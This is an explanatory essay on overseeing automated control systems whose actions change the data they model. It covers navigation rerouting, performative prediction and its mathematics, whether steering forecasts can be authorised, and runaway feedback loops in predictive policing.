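# Oversight of automated control systems that act on the environment they model

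## What are these systems, and what does it mean to oversee them?

An automated control system is software that uses a model of a flow, such as traffic, electricity, money, police patrols or paid work, to decide how to direct it. The software may operate equipment itself or advise people who then act. Its environment is the physical or social system it models and acts on, such as a road network or a stock market. Much of this software is ordinary optimisation code, and only some uses artificial intelligence. These systems are difficult to oversee because they keep changing what they measure, so the data they receive partly reflect their own earlier actions.

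A navigation app is the most familiar case. According to *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020), phones running Google's app report their location, which shows Google the current traffic but not what a road will be like in forty minutes. To predict that, machine-learning software combines current traffic with the historical pattern for each road. For example, traffic on a Californian freeway may move at 65 miles an hour early in the morning but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. If the software predicts heavy traffic ahead, the app offers another route, sometimes before the slowdown has begun. In Lau's example, a driver sets off on a clear road, and the app reroutes the trip around gridlock expected half an hour later.

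When Google forecasts a traffic jam and sends some drivers on a detour, their phones keep reporting their speeds, as do the phones of drivers who stay on the original road. Google is then measuring traffic that its own directions have changed. If the jam never forms, no one can tell from the speed data alone whether the forecast was wrong or the detour prevented the jam.

Google has since deliberately rerouted traffic to measure the effects. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. The researchers picked roughly 100 congested road segments in each city and raised the penalty that the routing algorithm assigned to them, so that trips with a comparable alternative went elsewhere. They switched whole cities between the altered and the ordinary algorithm on consecutive days and compared the results. The change rerouted under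 2% of observed trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2% at the median, and on the much larger set of roads that lost or gained traffic they rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest hours. These effects are small, and the company that runs the system measured them. They are also averages, which don't show where the extra traffic went. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to scattered roads around the edge of the region, which kept moving well but carried more vehicles past the people who live there.

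### The parts of a control system

This system has five parts that every control system has in some form. Sensors measure the environment; for Google these are largely drivers' phones. A model uses the measurements to estimate present conditions and forecast future ones. An objective specifies what the system should increase or reduce, such as a driver's travel time. An action is an output that changes the environment, here a suggested route. The environment is the road network and everyone driving on it, including people who have never used the app.

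Engineers have their own words for these parts. NIST's *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists sensors, a controller, and actuators, which are the valves, breakers, switches and motors that carry out a command. Its term for the objective is "set point", the target value for some quantity. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, pay more attention to the model. A controller can cause a loss even when no part is broken, if its model does not match the situation it is in. One example involves the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car moving with its engine off. On a ferry under way, every parked car is moving with its engine off. The devices worked and disabled the rental cars, which halted the ferry service until enough tow trucks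 arrived to remove them.

The objective deserves the closest scrutiny because it determines who benefits. Google's ordinary routing looks for a good route for each trip. The experiment added a penalty meant to help the network as a whole, and traffic shifted even though the phones, map and drivers stayed the same. Air traffic control makes this trade-off openly. Leveson and Thomas note that it optimises throughput for the whole airspace, which may leave an individual aircraft with a worse route. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial which actions earn the highest score. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that choosing how to score actions often amounts to a public policy decision.

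Setting the boundary of the environment is a similar choice. As Gilbert and colleagues put it, the designer decides whether people are part of the system's state at all. A routing model that tracks only travel times has no variable for noise, exhaust or danger on a side street. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people who neither run nor use the system. A system cannot account for an externality that its model leaves out.

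### The closed loop

A thermostat runs in a closed loop. It measures the room's temperature, turns on the boiler if the room is too cold, and measures again, so its outputs change the environment that supplies its next inputs. A boiler on a timer has no such feedback and heats the house for the same two hours whether the day is mild or freezing. Feedback is usually useful because it lets a system correct for things it doesn't model, such as an open window.

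Drivers diverted by Google's navigation change its live traffic data within minutes and its historical traffic patterns over weeks. Lau writes that after lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half in early 2020, Google adjusted its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks. A street that the app filled with detoured drivers three weeks ago could then appear naturally busy in the data. This effect matters most on long trips, because predictions for distant road segments rely more heavily on historical patterns, according to Google's developer documentation.

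Feedback loops work badly when information arrives late or when many people respond to it at once. The travel time on a driver's screen is already out of date, as *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) points out, and it leaves out what other drivers are deciding at that moment. If they all pick the road that was fastest, it may not stay fastest. Quicker reactions do not necessarily help. In the mathematical model in *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020), drivers who choose routes based on network-wide congestion can settle into a pattern that maximises flow, while drivers who reroute instantly at every junction may make traffic swing back and forth.

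Part of the problem is how companies build the software. *Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) traces navigation-induced congestion to the separation of traffic prediction from routing. Because the two developed as separate systems, the forecasts don't account for the routes being recommended. The paper proposes feeding those routes back into the prediction. The recommended routes affect traffic whether or not the designer includes that effect in the model.

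### Direct action and action through people

Some automated systems act directly, meaning that they issue a command and equipment carries it out with no further human choice. Examples are a signal controller that lengthens a green light and software that opens a breaker on the electricity grid. NIST groups such systems under "operational technology", programmable systems that can cause a direct change by controlling devices. Other systems act through people. They produce messages such as route advice, a published forecast or a patrol plan, which change nothing until a person acts on them. The distinction depends on who or what performs the last step, so if a grid engineer must press a key before the breaker opens, the software acts through her, even if she presses it every time.

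An engineer can test a direct action in advance, for example by checking that a command opens a breaker. When the system acts through people instead, the effect of a command depends on their judgement, habits and guesses about what everyone else will do. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to confuse control with obedience, since a pilot may not follow a controller's instruction even when a diagram shows it.

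*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how much the effect of a message depends on its audience. Commuters in a simple game choose each day between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each morning a broadcast names the road that was less crowded the day before. Fifty software agents running on a GPT model, given only this tip, averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently expecting the others to leave it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes, yet the crowding lasted for all 100 rounds. Six groups of 20 people read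 the same tip and warning and stayed close to an even split.

A two-road game is much simpler than a city's road network, and agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. Still, the same message produced different traffic from people and agents. When the researchers mixed 15 agents with five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. An operator (the organisation that runs a control system) learns little about how one audience will respond to a message by testing it on another.

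The law also has to distinguish systems that advise from systems that act, and operators have a stake in the distinction because a system that only advises sounds less in need of regulation. The EU's highest court considered the question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplied a credit score to a bank, which then decided on the loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would leave a gap in legal protection, since a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The score therefore counted as an automated decision in its own right wherever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a similar approach to the EU's AI Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas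 reports that under the draft a system's intended purpose determines its class, and that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status. An overseer therefore needs to know who takes the last step and how often that person departs from what the software proposed.

A weather forecast belongs in neither class. It can change what people do but not whether it rains, so the next day's rain gauge reading is a fair test of the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern stressed the difference between natural and social events in 1928, arguing that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome. Researchers now call this property performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes feedback loops as common in product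 recommendation and medical diagnosis but less common in weather prediction. Performativity depends on what is forecast, so although a snow forecast doesn't affect the snow, a forecast of traffic in the snow can change the traffic as soon as drivers hear it.

### Five domains

This also happens outside of roads. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Performative Prediction*, the article that founded the field, that predictions of where crime will occur influence police deployments, which may deter crime, and that predictions of stock prices drive the trading that sets prices. The same thing happens in electricity and work allocation.

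| Domain | What the system models | What it acts on | Form of action | Who bears the side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Speeds and volumes on each road | Signals; drivers' routes | Direct for signals, through people for routes | Residents of roads that take diverted cars; drivers without the app |
| Electricity | Demand, generation and flows on lines | Breakers, generators, batteries | Mostly direct | Customers who lose supply; neighbouring networks |
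| Trading | Prices and orders | Purchases and sales | Direct for automated orders, through people for published forecasts | Other investors; savers whose funds hold the same shares |
| Policing | Places or people at risk of crime | Patrols and stops | Through people | Residents of heavily patrolled areas; people wrongly listed |
| Work allocation | Demand for rides or deliveries; available workers | Job offers, pay and prompts | Through people | Drivers and couriers; customers in areas with higher fares |

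*Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) describes real cases that support the last column in three of the rows. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms responded to rapid selling by selling more, and investors lost billions of dollars within minutes. Uber's software nudged drivers to take fewer breaks and accept lower-paid work. In Chicago, a police list prioritized people who had more contact with the police, officers followed the list, and the new contacts went back into the software. Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, who had no criminal record, was put on the list after he was injured in a drive-by shooting. In March 2017, immigration agents without a warrant tackled him in his home.

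The evidence on road navigation is mixed. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) cites many documented cases of local congestion linked to navigation apps, and a Google Maps simulation of Salt Lake City in which routing cut average travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. City-wide averages can improve even as congestion worsens in one neighbourhood.

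### The four tasks of oversight

Overseeing such a system involves four tasks. The first is permission, in which somebody decides before use whether the system may run, with what objective and within what operating limits. These limits are bounds on the system's actions, enforced by something other than the model. The second is supervision while the system runs, by staff who can stop it and hand over to a fallback, meaning a simpler controller or a manual procedure. The third is an audit of effects, which compares what happened to users and outsiders with what would have happened otherwise. The fourth is redress, which gives people harmed by the system a way to contest its outputs and obtain correction or compensation.

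An operator can carry out the first three tasks alone. In the ten-city experiment, Google's researchers and their collaborators chose the segments, ran the diversion and measured the effects. A regulator can make permission a legal requirement, inspect a system in use or order an independent audit. Courts are mostly involved in redress, though a ruling such as SCHUFA also changes what operators must plan for. The affected public brings complaints and evidence. Matias and Wright also want the public involved in governance, arguing that assessing impact requires measuring an effect, judging whether it is good or bad, and then determining who is responsible and what to do.

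Gilbert and colleagues emphasise permission most. They argue that the main risks in reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so checking behaviour afterwards is not enough. They propose "Reward Reports", documents that designers keep up to date to record what the system optimises, which feedback it takes in and why. Regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups would examine these reports. But permission alone is not sufficient either. Matias and Wright stress that algorithms that adapt to people are hard to predict, which limits what any test before launch can establish.

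Leveson and Thomas fit the tasks together as a stack of control loops, in which software controls a process, staff control the software, and managers and regulators sit above the staff. Regulation, insurance and the courts count as controls alongside interlocks and valves. Like any controller, an overseer needs measurements, a working model of the layer below and some action to take. Drawing the stack can expose where one of these is missing. A regulator that can fine an operator but sees only the operator's own accuracy figures lacks adequate feedback. A city council may hear from residents about detours but have no authority over the routing. Catalan-Ramirez was worse placed than either, because he did not know that his name was on a list and so had nothing to contest.

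## How does a forecast change the thing it forecasts?

A forecast changes its own outcome only if people hear it, believe it and can act on it. If a forecaster with few readers predicts that a bank will fail, hardly anyone will notice, as van Basshuysen points out in *Performative Power in Science*. If a prominent economist makes the same prediction, savers may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail as a result. Ortmann (2025) uses this case in *Performative Paternalism* to illustrate what the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) called a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that helps make itself true. Traffic forecasts are often self-defeating. If an app predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and fill it up.

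### Can a public forecast be correct?

Morgenstern thought this effect ruled out accurate public forecasts of the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the reaction to a forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. In it, forecasts and outcomes are both numbers from 0 to 1, and R(f) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast f. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. On a graph of R(f) against f, the points where forecast and outcome agree form the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point will be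 correct even if publishing it affects the outcome.

The proof requires R to be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the economist John Muth built on the result in his 1961 work on rational expectations, the theory that people's expectations agree on average with the economic model's predictions. The article also cites Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the result rarely applies because human reactions are not so smooth.

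Models can also change a market by changing how traders calculate. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003) studied the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where traders deal in options, which are rights to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. Traders there adopted a theory of what options should cost. As Ortmann recounts, the market then matched the theory more closely than before, so the theory's later accuracy was weak evidence that it had described the market correctly before traders adopted it.

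MacKenzie later distinguished three strengths of effect, which De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) summarise in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*. Generic performativity means only that people use a model. Effective performativity means that using the model changes behaviour. "Barnesian" performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using the model makes the world more like it.

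### Two roads and a forecast

A small example shows how the feedback works. Road A takes 5 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 drivers on it, so with N drivers it takes 5 + N/50 minutes. Each morning 1,000 drivers see a forecast f for road A and choose between it and another road. At a forecast of 10 minutes they all take road A, and each further minute sends 40 of them elsewhere:

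N = 1000 − 40(f − 10)

Substituting this into the travel time gives a true time of 33 − 0.8f minutes. The higher the forecast, the faster the road.

Now suppose the operator publishes yesterday's actual time as today's forecast. The table shows what happens after a first forecast of 15 minutes, both with these drivers and with drivers who respond twice as strongly. In the second case, each minute of the forecast diverts 80 drivers, and the true time is 41 − 1.6f.

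| Day | Forecast | Actual time | Forecast, doubled response | Actual time, doubled response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 19.4 | 10.7 | 23.8 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 23.8 | 5.0 |

With the ordinary response, each error is 80% as large as the last and in the opposite direction, and the forecast settles at 18.3 minutes. With the doubled response, each error is 60% larger than the last. By day 6 the forecast has emptied road A. After that the road alternates between empty and full, with travel times of 5 and 25 minutes, and the forecast is wrong by 20 minutes every day.

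Even for the more responsive drivers, a forecast of 15.8 minutes would be correct, but the operator never reaches it by republishing the latest result. If the operator more cautiously publishes the midpoint between yesterday's forecast and yesterday's actual time, the forecasts run 15, 16, 15.7, 15.8 and stay there. The swings therefore depend on how the operator updates the forecast as well as on the drivers.

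If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some value, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose every driver avoids road A when the forecast trip time is 15 minutes or more, and takes it otherwise. Any forecast below 15 minutes then leads to a trip of 25 minutes, and any forecast of 15 or more leaves the road empty, so the trip takes 5 minutes.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues generalised this kind of reasoning to machine learning in 2020. A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The two-road example has only one parameter, the forecast f. Central to their work is the distribution map D(θ), the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. For road A, D(f) assigns probability 1 to a single travel time, 33 − 0.8f. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from the same distribution whichever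 model is in use.

The performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one piece of data, E means the average, and the loss is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Since θ appears in both the loss and the distribution, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data used to score them.

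Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that arrived under the old one. This is what the road operator does by republishing the latest time. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The smoothness β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and the convexity γ is the minimum rate at which the loss curves upwards. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the end point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error on road A, β and γ are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1. The ordinary drivers have a sensitivity of 0.8 and the more responsive ones 1.6, which is why the forecasts settle in the first case and swing in the second. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth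 and strongly convex, and there are known cases in which retraining never settles when any one of the conditions fails.

An operator rarely knows ε, and it may not be small. *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, considers staff who use a model's advice. If an update makes the advice differ noticeably from what they expect, they may stop trusting it and decide for themselves, even if the new model is more accurate. A small change in the parameters would then cause a large change in the results. The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so that the same model always produces the same data. Drivers misled by a forecast last week may react to it differently this week.

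### Stability is not the same as accuracy

A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. It is performatively optimal if no model could achieve a lower performative risk. On road A, a forecast of 18.3 minutes is both, because its error is zero. When outcomes are uncertain, stable and optimal models can differ greatly.

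In the bank example, suppose that when an economist publishes a probability of failure f, the true probability becomes 0.5 + 0.8(f − 0.5). A forecast of 50% is calibrated, meaning it matches how often such banks then fail, but it doesn't help identify which ones will fail. Its average squared error is 0.25. If she publishes 100%, then 90% of the banks fail, and if she publishes 0%, then 10% fail. In both cases the error falls to 0.1. The calibrated forecast has the largest error of any she could publish.

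An economist who starts with a forecast of 90% and keeps retraining sees 82% of banks fail, publishes 82%, sees about 76% fail, and drifts down to 50%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems retraining reliably converges even though the only stable model has the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly enough to the model. But their bound on the distance grows with ε, the strength of that response, and in the bank example it is too loose to rule out any forecast.

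Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the continuity condition of the 1950s proof. He shows that, however outcomes respond to the forecast, a forecaster who may pick at random between different numbers can efficiently find predictions that pass a chosen set of calibration tests. He also proves that a forecast can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so a calibrated forecast may not be useful. For the drivers who all switch at 15 minutes, an operator could toss a coin each morning and publish either 14.99 or 15. The trips would take 25 minutes on half the days and 5 on the rest. Their average of 15 would match the forecasts almost perfectly, but every forecast would be wrong by about 10 minutes.

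Stability is nevertheless much easier to check than optimality. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), an analyst can confirm stability with data from the model in use, by checking that no other model fits those data better. To confirm optimality, the analyst must know how every alternative would perform on the different data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the operator finds no reason in the collected data to doubt the model. An overseer who accepts a good fit to recent data as proof that a system works has checked only for stability.

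### What a feedback loop alters

In the bank and road examples the forecast changes the outcome directly, but a decision can feed back in other ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops into five types by which part of the process the decision alters. Lending can involve all five at once.

| What the decision alters | Type of loop | Example in lending |
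|---|---|---|
| Who is sampled | Sampling | People in a group that often meets refusal stop applying |
| The person | Individual | A loan changes the borrower's real ability to repay |
| Features, the recorded facts about a person | Feature | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| The outcome | Outcome | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| The training data | Model | The lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

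The road forecast is of the outcome type, and it creates a feedback loop only because the operator uses the resulting travel times for its next forecast. A lender's decisions create a loop through its training data because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore cannot correct a mistaken refusal. There would be no such loop if the lender could record an outcome for every applicant, whatever it had decided.

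The type of feedback loop affects what goes wrong, and some loops are beneficial. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform with 1,000 users, split about evenly between two groups, one of which was less interested in the content. When users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained, the less interested group shrank from 504 people to 89. In another simulation, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but its recommendations produced new and accurate information about what those users liked, and the bias disappeared.

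People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. A loan applicant might open extra credit lines to improve a score without becoming more able to repay. This resembles Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful when people treat it as a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performativity is broader and can occur without any attempt at manipulation, as when drivers follow directions onto a small road after a concert and congest it.

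Engineers call a loop positive if it amplifies a change and negative if it counteracts one. Pagan and colleagues warn that negative feedback does not guarantee stability. The loop on Road A is negative because a high forecast lowers the travel time, but it still swings out of control with the more responsive drivers. Positive feedback can also be stable, as in the bank's case, where retraining settles.

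### Learning and steering

There are two ways to lower performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model θ with the model φ now in use. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of θ on data from the distribution D, they split the total as follows:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The part before the brackets is the new model's error under present conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The part in brackets is the change in error that occurs because the new model shifts the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Suppose the economist now publishes 50% and considers publishing 0%. Under present conditions half the banks fail, so the new forecast would have an error of 0.5, twice that of the old one. But publishing it would calm savers and lower the error by 0.4, to 0.1, so all of the improvement would come from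 steering. Publishing 100% would give the same error, but nine banks in ten would fail instead of one in ten.

As Perdomo notes, an operator can also use a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of a correct forecast. Suppose that the alternative to road A always takes 20 minutes, and that the operator wants the shortest average trip. With the accurate forecast of 18.3 minutes, 667 drivers take road A and 333 take the other road, and the average trip is 18.9 minutes. The average is lowest, at 17.2 minutes, when only 375 drivers take road A. To get that split, the operator must publish a forecast of 25.6 minutes for road A, which then actually takes 12.5 minutes.

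The false forecast saves the 1,000 drivers a total of about 28 hours each morning, but not all of them benefit. The 375 who stay on road A save almost 6 minutes each. Another 292 move to the slower road and lose 1.7 minutes each, because they believed a forecast that was 13 minutes too high. If they knew the true time, they would move back.

### Who may authorise a steering forecast?

Whether an operator may publish the 25.6-minute forecast depends on authority as well as travel times. Ortmann sets out four objections to using scientific models to steer people, and all of them apply here. The operator hides its attempt to move traffic by presenting it as a prediction. It takes a decision that would normally belong to a road authority. It misrepresents the road. And it imposes a goal that others may reject, such as a shorter average travel time at the expense of people who live beside the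 second road.

Ortmann does not conclude that steering is always wrong. Central banks publish forecasts partly to anchor inflation expectations, and governments hire economists to design auctions to make bidders behave in a certain way. These cases are easier to defend because those steering have a mandate and act openly. By this standard, a public body responsible for both roads has a better claim to authorise steering than a navigation company whose authority comes only from having many users. Such a company's influence depends on its performative power, a measure of how far it can change behaviour by changing its algorithm.

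However, a mandate would not make the false number acceptable. The forecast works only while drivers believe it is honest, so a road authority that disclosed the policy would probably lose the effect. It could openly pursue the same split of traffic with a toll on road A, or with route advice that drivers know is designed for the whole network. Google's ten-city experiment showed that an operator can steer drivers by choosing which routes it proposes. That leaves open who approved the objective and whether drivers knew about it.

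Ortmann also defends some steering without consent, under narrow conditions. His example is a model from game theory that treats climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which every country gains by continuing to emit, no matter what the others do. Governments that believe the model may give up on cooperation and so help to make it true. He argues that if the prevailing model already does harm in this way, choosing to keep it also has consequences, and scientists have to justify whichever model they promote. A road operator needs this defence less, because it can steer traffic openly.

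### Correct the effect or use it?

Researchers disagree about whether performativity is a fault in a model or something to exploit. Fybish and Susnjak summarise two positions described by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the mitigation view, modellers should predict how people will respond to a forecast and adjust it. On the appraisal view, performativity can be a merit, and a model deserves credit for the good it brings about. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because mitigation may lose benefits and appraisal may let modellers' values shape their models and damage their credibility.

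The accurate road forecast is a case of mitigation, since its figure of 18.3 minutes already includes the drivers' response. It is honest, but it makes the average trip 1.7 minutes longer than the false forecast does. Ortmann reports Khosrowi's argument that modellers who put accuracy first have also selected an outcome, so they cannot claim that their choice is neutral. This is a sound reason to publish the extra travel time that results from an accurate forecast. It doesn't establish that deception is an equally good option, because a misled driver loses both time and the chance to decide for herself.

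The dispute became explicit over epidemic models. Van Basshuysen, White and Khosrowi examined a COVID-19 model from Imperial College London that may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. They argue that performativity can make such a model's predictions wrong, but also gives it another way to succeed, by changing the course of the epidemic. They would credit a model for this only in retrospect, and they reject building one to produce a desired reaction. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied that performativity is "never a legitimate purpose for a model", since the public should weigh the drawbacks of measures such as distancing for itself. In *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), van Basshuysen went further than he had with White and Khosrowi, defending performativity as a legitimate purpose in some cases, such as the design of markets and other economic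 mechanisms.

Giving credit afterwards has a practical weakness. If cases stay low, modellers can say that their alarming forecast prevented the worst, even if their model was bad. Ortmann notes that this claim is hard to assess without knowing what would have happened otherwise. He also doubts that modellers who expect a reaction can simply ignore it while they build the model.

Winsberg and Harvard want modellers to offer conditional projections, which state what will happen if people act a certain way. This works well for a doctor, whose patient can decide alone whether to exercise, but less well when the result depends on what everyone else does. In Ortmann's example, an economist correctly states that a bank run will begin if 10% of customers withdraw their money. The warning makes customers nervous, and now 5% is enough. A road operator that announced "18 minutes if two-thirds of you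 take road A" would face a similar difficulty, because no driver controls what the other 999 do.

Khosrowi proposes a rule he calls orthogonality, under which modellers' choices should stay the same whichever social outcome they prefer. Ortmann objects that putting accuracy above consequences is itself a value judgement. The rule could still help an overseer, who could check whether an operator's forecasts changed when its commercial interests did.

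De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a model, the staff who use it and the institution around them keep changing together with the population, so the best solution changes while engineers look for it. They cite a Mexican system for targeting social services, whose interventions reshape the household profiles it later receives as data. They therefore reject the search for a final, stable model and call for "continuous institutional engagement". They say an institution should keep comparing the system's effects with its own previous practice, and that the people with a stake in the results, rather than technicians, should choose the objectives.

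De Unánue and Sobrino's argument is a better answer to the question of authority than the mathematics, which cannot determine whether shorter trips are worth more than a quiet street. But they support it with examples from public-sector projects and do not test whether institutions that follow it get better results. Continuous attention can also do harm if nobody has estimated how strongly people respond to the forecast. For example, if staff corrected the road forecast every morning for the more responsive drivers, each correction would make the next day's error larger.

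## Why can a system look accurate while doing harm?

Operators usually find faults in forecasting software by comparing its forecasts with what happened. A mismatch prompts somebody to investigate. A self-fulfilling prediction may produce no mismatch, because acting on it moves the outcome towards the forecast. The software then passes the check even if the forecast was baseless and the action did harm.

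Suppose a city has 100 districts, with 40 offences a week in each. Because of a bug, the police department's new software labels ten random districts high-crime every week. With ordinary patrols, officers record 10 of a district's 40 offences. With extra patrols, they record 20. The department sends extra patrols to the ten labelled districts, so officers record twice as much crime there as in the others, and the software seems to work very well. If the department had ignored the forecasts and patrolled as usual, officers would have recorded 10 offences in every district, and the bug would have been obvious.

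Several reasonable-looking steps keep the bug hidden. The department treats recorded crime as a fact about each district, although it depends partly on patrols. It sends patrols where the software predicts crime, which changes the records. Its analysts then compare the forecast with those records, find a match and trust the software more. The supplier may train the next version on the same records, so the bug's effects become evidence for future forecasts. Dividing the work between the supplier and the department makes this harder to notice. The supplier doesn't decide where patrols go, and the commanders who do don't see how the software makes its forecasts, so neither has a reason to ask whether the patrols made the forecasts come true.

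Only some checks fail in this way. A survey asking residents about crimes against them would find no difference between the labelled districts and the rest. Even the police records would show a problem if the software forecast exact numbers, such as 15 recorded offences in a district where extra patrols then recorded 20. A forecast that only ranks places or people is much easier to fulfil, because any effect in the predicted direction confirms it.

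### Patrols that follow the records

Police databases contain the crimes that police learn about, which depend partly on where officers go. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a crime-forecasting algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

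That disparity came from the old records alone. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra incidents to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already targeted.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home, so the survey-based map might be wrong. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that the feedback result did not depend on the map. She is right about the feedback, which follows from the 20% increase. But that increase is an assumption, and the whole study is a simulation. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no forecasts issued by PredPol, and that independent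 studies are rare because vendors have not released their raw data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a recorded incident, and its colour shows the district. Every day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols that district. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

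Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records start with 10 incidents in the first and 5 in the second. The officer's chance of patrolling the first district is 10/15, or two thirds. When she finds her first crime, the chance that it is in the first district is also two thirds, because the crime rates are equal. The first district's share of the records then becomes 11/16, or 10/16 if the crime was in the second district. On average, the new share is

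2/3 × 11/16 + 1/3 × 10/16 = 2/3

The expected share of patrols also stays at two thirds after every later discovery, and nothing moves it back to the half that equal crime rates would justify.

A real city would see a single outcome, not the average. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution over numbers from 0 to 1. Its shape here depends only on the starting counts of 10 and 5. In about one city in eleven, the second district would end up with most of the patrols. If each district had started with a single incident, every split would be equally likely. Whatever the split, the forecasts would look accurate, because a district that received 70% of the patrols would supply about 70% of the new incidents.

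The result is more extreme when the districts' crime rates differ. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district provably gets all the patrols, but only in the very long run. If each district started with ten records, the second would get two thirds of the patrols only after about 30,000 recorded incidents, ignoring chance variation. At one patrol a day, that would take nearly 800 years.

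Larger differences in crime speed up the process. Discarding old data does too, because each new incident then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues also simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, deleting about 1% of the records each day. The simulations ended up sending every patrol to one area, although estimated drug use justified sending only 56.7% of patrols there.

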